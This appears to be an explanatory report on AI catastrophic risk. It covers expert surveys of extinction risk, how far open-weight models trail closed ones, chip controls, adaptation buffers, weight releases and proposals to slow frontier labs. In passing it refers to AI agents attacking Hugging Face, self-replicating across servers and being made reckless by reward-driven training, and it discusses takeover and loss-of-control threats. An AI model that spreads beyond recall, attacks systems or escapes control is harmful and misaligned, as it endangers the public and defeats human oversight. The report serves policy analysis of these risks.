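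The study is less reassuring about harms short of extinction. Its definition excluded the collapse of society, so a nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors would not count. According to The Sociable, the study concluded that AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. The researchers also started from dangers that people already understand. A much more intelligent system might find another way to kill everyone, but nobody can say how likely that is without knowing the method.

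### What experts expect

Experts could in principle estimate the probability of each of these steps, but surveys have mostly asked them for the final probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into four conditional probabilities and reports no known survey that has asked experts for them. The existing figures therefore provide very little evidence about whether experts fear copies spreading, a sudden takeover, or something else.

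The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, predates all the models in the incidents of 2026. Its 2,778 participants had published at leading AI conferences. In one version of its main question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large figures.

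More recent groups have given answers ranging from a few percent to about half. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question with a deadline of 2100. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have estimated the chance of human extinction or near-extinction from any cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard that was not chosen for expertise.

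| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 | Not given | 5%, of which about 3 points from AI |
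| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same as in 2023, but if AI development continued unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from who answered. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already think the risk is serious, and people who go to a public event about it may be worried too. The questions also differ. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Someone who expects humanity to live comfortably under machines it cannot overrule could answer 30% to the summit's question and almost zero to the one on Metaculus.

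Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts knew least about such ideas. The survey cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to look them up.

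Experts who agree about the future may still give different estimates of the risk from AI, because they disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Some respondents expected AI to be so widely involved that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought wars and pandemics could still happen largely without AI, so they attributed a smaller share of the total risk to it.

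The same survey offers slight evidence about how well such groups predict events. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was a different kind of restriction, but governments may be moving faster than the experts expected.

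Opinion may have shifted again since the attack on Hugging Face. In September Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Neither Christiano's warning nor the survey result implies a particular probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may want to slow down as much as someone who puts it at 50%, if both think a delay would do little harm.

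## Can the spread of advanced AI be slowed, and should it be?

The value of a delay depends partly on how soon others can match what only the leading companies can do today. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, by an average of four months on its index of general ability. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, includes an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

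Estimates like these turn a difference in test scores into a difference in time. Researchers find out when a closed model first did as well as the best open model, and count the months in between. Epoch's index combines many tests, while its October estimate covers only one subject, in which open models may be further behind. On the combined index, the average gap in scores was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

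Open models' lag in cybersecurity has also been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag of open models by months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Training a model on questions that resemble a published test, even by accident, raises its score more than its ability. If this explains the difference, estimates based on public tests understate how far behind open models are.

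The estimate also depends on when it is made, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. An estimate made just after a strong open release is therefore lower than one made just before the next. Comparisons with models on sale also leave out those that companies withhold from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The time a model is withheld gives people building defences longer to prepare, provided the company tells them what the model can do.

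The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models could therefore stay equally far behind closed ones for years while the models anyone can download become steadily more dangerous.

### Treating chips like uranium

Some researchers want governments to make the lag much longer, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper proposes that states keep advanced AI from terrorists, as they already try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

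One proposed nonproliferation policy has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips, license their sale and require features that verify each chip's location. Companies would protect model weights from spies, thieves and their own staff. They would also build safeguards into their models and let only vetted customers use the most dangerous capabilities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on bombs needing a scarce material that nobody can copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a thief takes some, the owner has less, and inspectors who measure the stock can notice.

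AI chips are similar in some ways. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. But companies buy them by the million for ordinary business, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train and eight to run one copy. Smugglers with 100 chips could not realistically train it, but if they had its weights, they could run twelve copies. Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping a group from building an advanced model than from using one.

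The comparison is weakest for model weights. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and one leak can supply everybody, as happened with LLaMA. Until weights leak, though, they are very large files kept in a small number of buildings, and guarding them is feasible. If a company limited the total outgoing traffic from its servers to one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost six days to extract the 500 gigabytes of a compressed trillion-parameter model, and the company might detect the theft in that time.

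AI researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, whereas nobody has found a way to make an atomic bomb from a few grams of plutonium. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 processors to train today would take about 370 in three years. A government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to control ever smaller groups of chips, the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

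US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022 but changed several times, are a partial test of whether the spread of advanced AI can be slowed. Leading Chinese open-weight models are still only a few months behind the best closed ones, but without the restrictions the lag might have been shorter, or Chinese companies might be ahead.

Amodei wants to tighten export controls on chips. The Decoder reports that his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three American bills on chips that Amodei now supports. Even if such laws worked perfectly, the weights of Chinese models would remain on computers around the world, including in the countries that passed those laws.

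### Using the time to prepare

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that because the cost of AI is falling, a government trying to keep a given ability scarce would need increasingly intrusive control over computers and knowledge. She recommended instead using what she called *adaptation buffers*, the periods between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and the point at which it becomes widely available.

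The first appearance of a dangerous capability serves as a warning. If a leading model became able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a government would know that cheaper models would probably be able to do the same later. It could use this buffer to make DNA suppliers check their orders, improve the detection of outbreaks and stock protective equipment. Toner's approach is one form of resilience, but it still benefits from good security at AI companies, because theft of the model's weights would end the buffer early.

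Whether four to seven months is enough depends on what people have to do in that time. Suppose a new ability exposes a weakness in ten million computers, and every two months their owners fix half of those still vulnerable. After four months 2.5 million would remain vulnerable, and after seven months about 900,000. The extra three months would protect about 1.6 million computers, but an attacker would still have many targets.

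Real owners vary far more than this. A browser can update itself within days, while a hospital may be unable to replace an old scanner for years. The Conficker worm spread widely even though a fix was already available. Protecting people against a new disease takes longer than updating a browser. In 2020, even an exceptional effort took about eleven months to get from the published genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first widely used vaccines.

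Defenders can also give attackers information by publishing security fixes. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Once a fix is public, its developers may have only days to distribute it, however many months the buffer lasts.

A buffer of four to seven months is therefore long enough to find and fix weaknesses in software that updates itself, if companies give defenders early access. It is too short for hospitals, power grids or vaccine factories to prepare from scratch. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Slower preparations need to begin before a dangerous ability appears, although that is when funding is hardest to get.

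Self-replication involves a second lag, which is the time it takes for a small model to match an open model that needs an expensive server. The larger model has few places to spread, so this lag gives defenders more time. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which suggests that the second lag is months rather than years.

### Whether to release the weights

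Each new open-weight release removes part of the buffer, so the dispute over releases is largely about who benefits when the buffer shrinks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Interconnects also cites large savings once an open model can do a given task. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and a company can change suppliers without asking permission.

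Researchers also need model weights to check developers' claims. The Toronto worm, Palisade's chain of servers and Anthropic's television boxes all used open-weight models, but Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Supporters of open release often judge it by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do:

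marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone who wants to restrict a model should identify a particular threat, work out how serious it already is with search engines and closed models, consider existing defences, and then show what the open model changes. They found that most research on misuse at that time had not done this. A model that only repeats information available in a library adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming in a news report.

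The marginal-risk test is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose ten developers each release a model that raises some risk 10% above the level after the previous release. Each can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is small, but together they have raised the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first release, would reveal the increase.

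The test can also overlook whether anyone can later withdraw an ability. An open model may add nothing at release because a closed model already does the same thing. But if people later discover a dangerous use, the closed model's owner can block it for everyone, while the open model's developer can only publish a warning. Some developers of open models also do not try very hard to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology with possible military uses. Even if a developer adds refusals, users can remove them by further training.

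Releasing a model's weights is permanent, which is a good reason to wait when the dangers are uncertain. A developer that waits six months loses six months of benefits but can still release the model at any time. Waiting often achieves little, because a competitor may release a similar model the next month. But every developer can say this about the others, so it is more a reason for them to agree to wait than a reason to publish. An agreement would have to include Chinese companies, because they make the best open-weight models.

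A reasonable rule would restrict a model only if it has an ability that could kill many people or help an AI system spread too widely to be recalled, and if independent testers find that existing models lack that ability. Most models would pass. The rule would still require that each model be tested beforehand and that someone have the authority to block its release.

### Slowing the leading companies

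Proposals made in autumn 2026 call for pacing, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues define as controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), they argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or *distil* (train a new model on another's output).

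How a slowdown in closed models would affect proliferation depends largely on how much open models rely on them. Suppose both improve by one unit a month and open models are three units behind, a lag of three months. If closed models slow to half a unit a month and open models depend on them completely, both slow down and the lag doubles to six months. If open models keep improving at their old speed, they catch up in six months. The truth is probably in between, since Chinese companies do their own research and also learn from American models.

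Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan.

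Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law based on the plan. Among other provisions, the law would impose a waiting period, initially 60–90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

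He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

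In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most of the progress would still happen because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. Anthropic also wanted to improve security, and preventing even one theft of the weights would do more to limit proliferation than a delay of a few days.

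Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again to each new model. Lifland expects a wait of 60–90 days to postpone fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

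Neither measure comes close to the year or two Amodei hoped for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, but say even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used the year to agree on something more durable.

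These estimates all depend on models of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If AI helps researchers less than the AI Futures Project assumes, a waiting period will delay progress less, because it withholds only that help, but the situation will also be less urgent.

Lifland thinks several years of slowdown are needed. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, then resume slowly if China refused. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the controls on chips, but China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

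### Limits on ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes instead that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since having to show that its safeguards are good enough could slow a company down. But the proposal does not yet restrict anybody, because it gives no figure for the first limit and names no one to judge the safeguards.

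OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as a shared yardstick. Take a text of N tokens, and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Then

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

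Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

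Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how well they write code or break into computers. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and work on reinforcement learning instead. It could also choose test material that the model predicts badly, so that the model seems weaker and stays within the limit.

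Kaplan's last objection is the most serious one for the risk of rogue AI. Misra blamed the Hugging Face attack on what training had rewarded, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspected something similar about Mythos 5. If they are right, a limit on loss alone would encourage more of the training that may have made these agents reckless. Pachocki did propose combining loss with other measurements, which would help if those measurements covered how agents behave once they are fully trained.

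### Models already downloaded

Proposals to slow AI differ in how they would handle future model files, but none would take back files that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Open weights people already have | Later open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in companies | No effect | Might find weak security before a thief does |
| Waiting periods and caps on research | No effect | Probably slower to improve, with less to distil |
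| Anthropic's six-week delay | No effect | Better security could prevent a leak of the next model |
| OpenAI's limits on ability | No effect | Capped only if their developers join |
| Control of chips | Could restrict who runs the largest models | Harder to train |
| Adaptation buffers | Harder to use against prepared targets | The same, if defences are ready in time |

Chip controls and defences are the only measures listed here that affect copies already in circulation. A gaming computer can run a small model without anyone's approval, but the largest open-weight models need servers that most people rent. The companies that rent them out could refuse to run a model known to be dangerous, or require customers to keep safeguards in place. This would reduce the number of people using the model but would not bring it back under anyone's control, because a determined user could buy a server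 or look for a less careful company.
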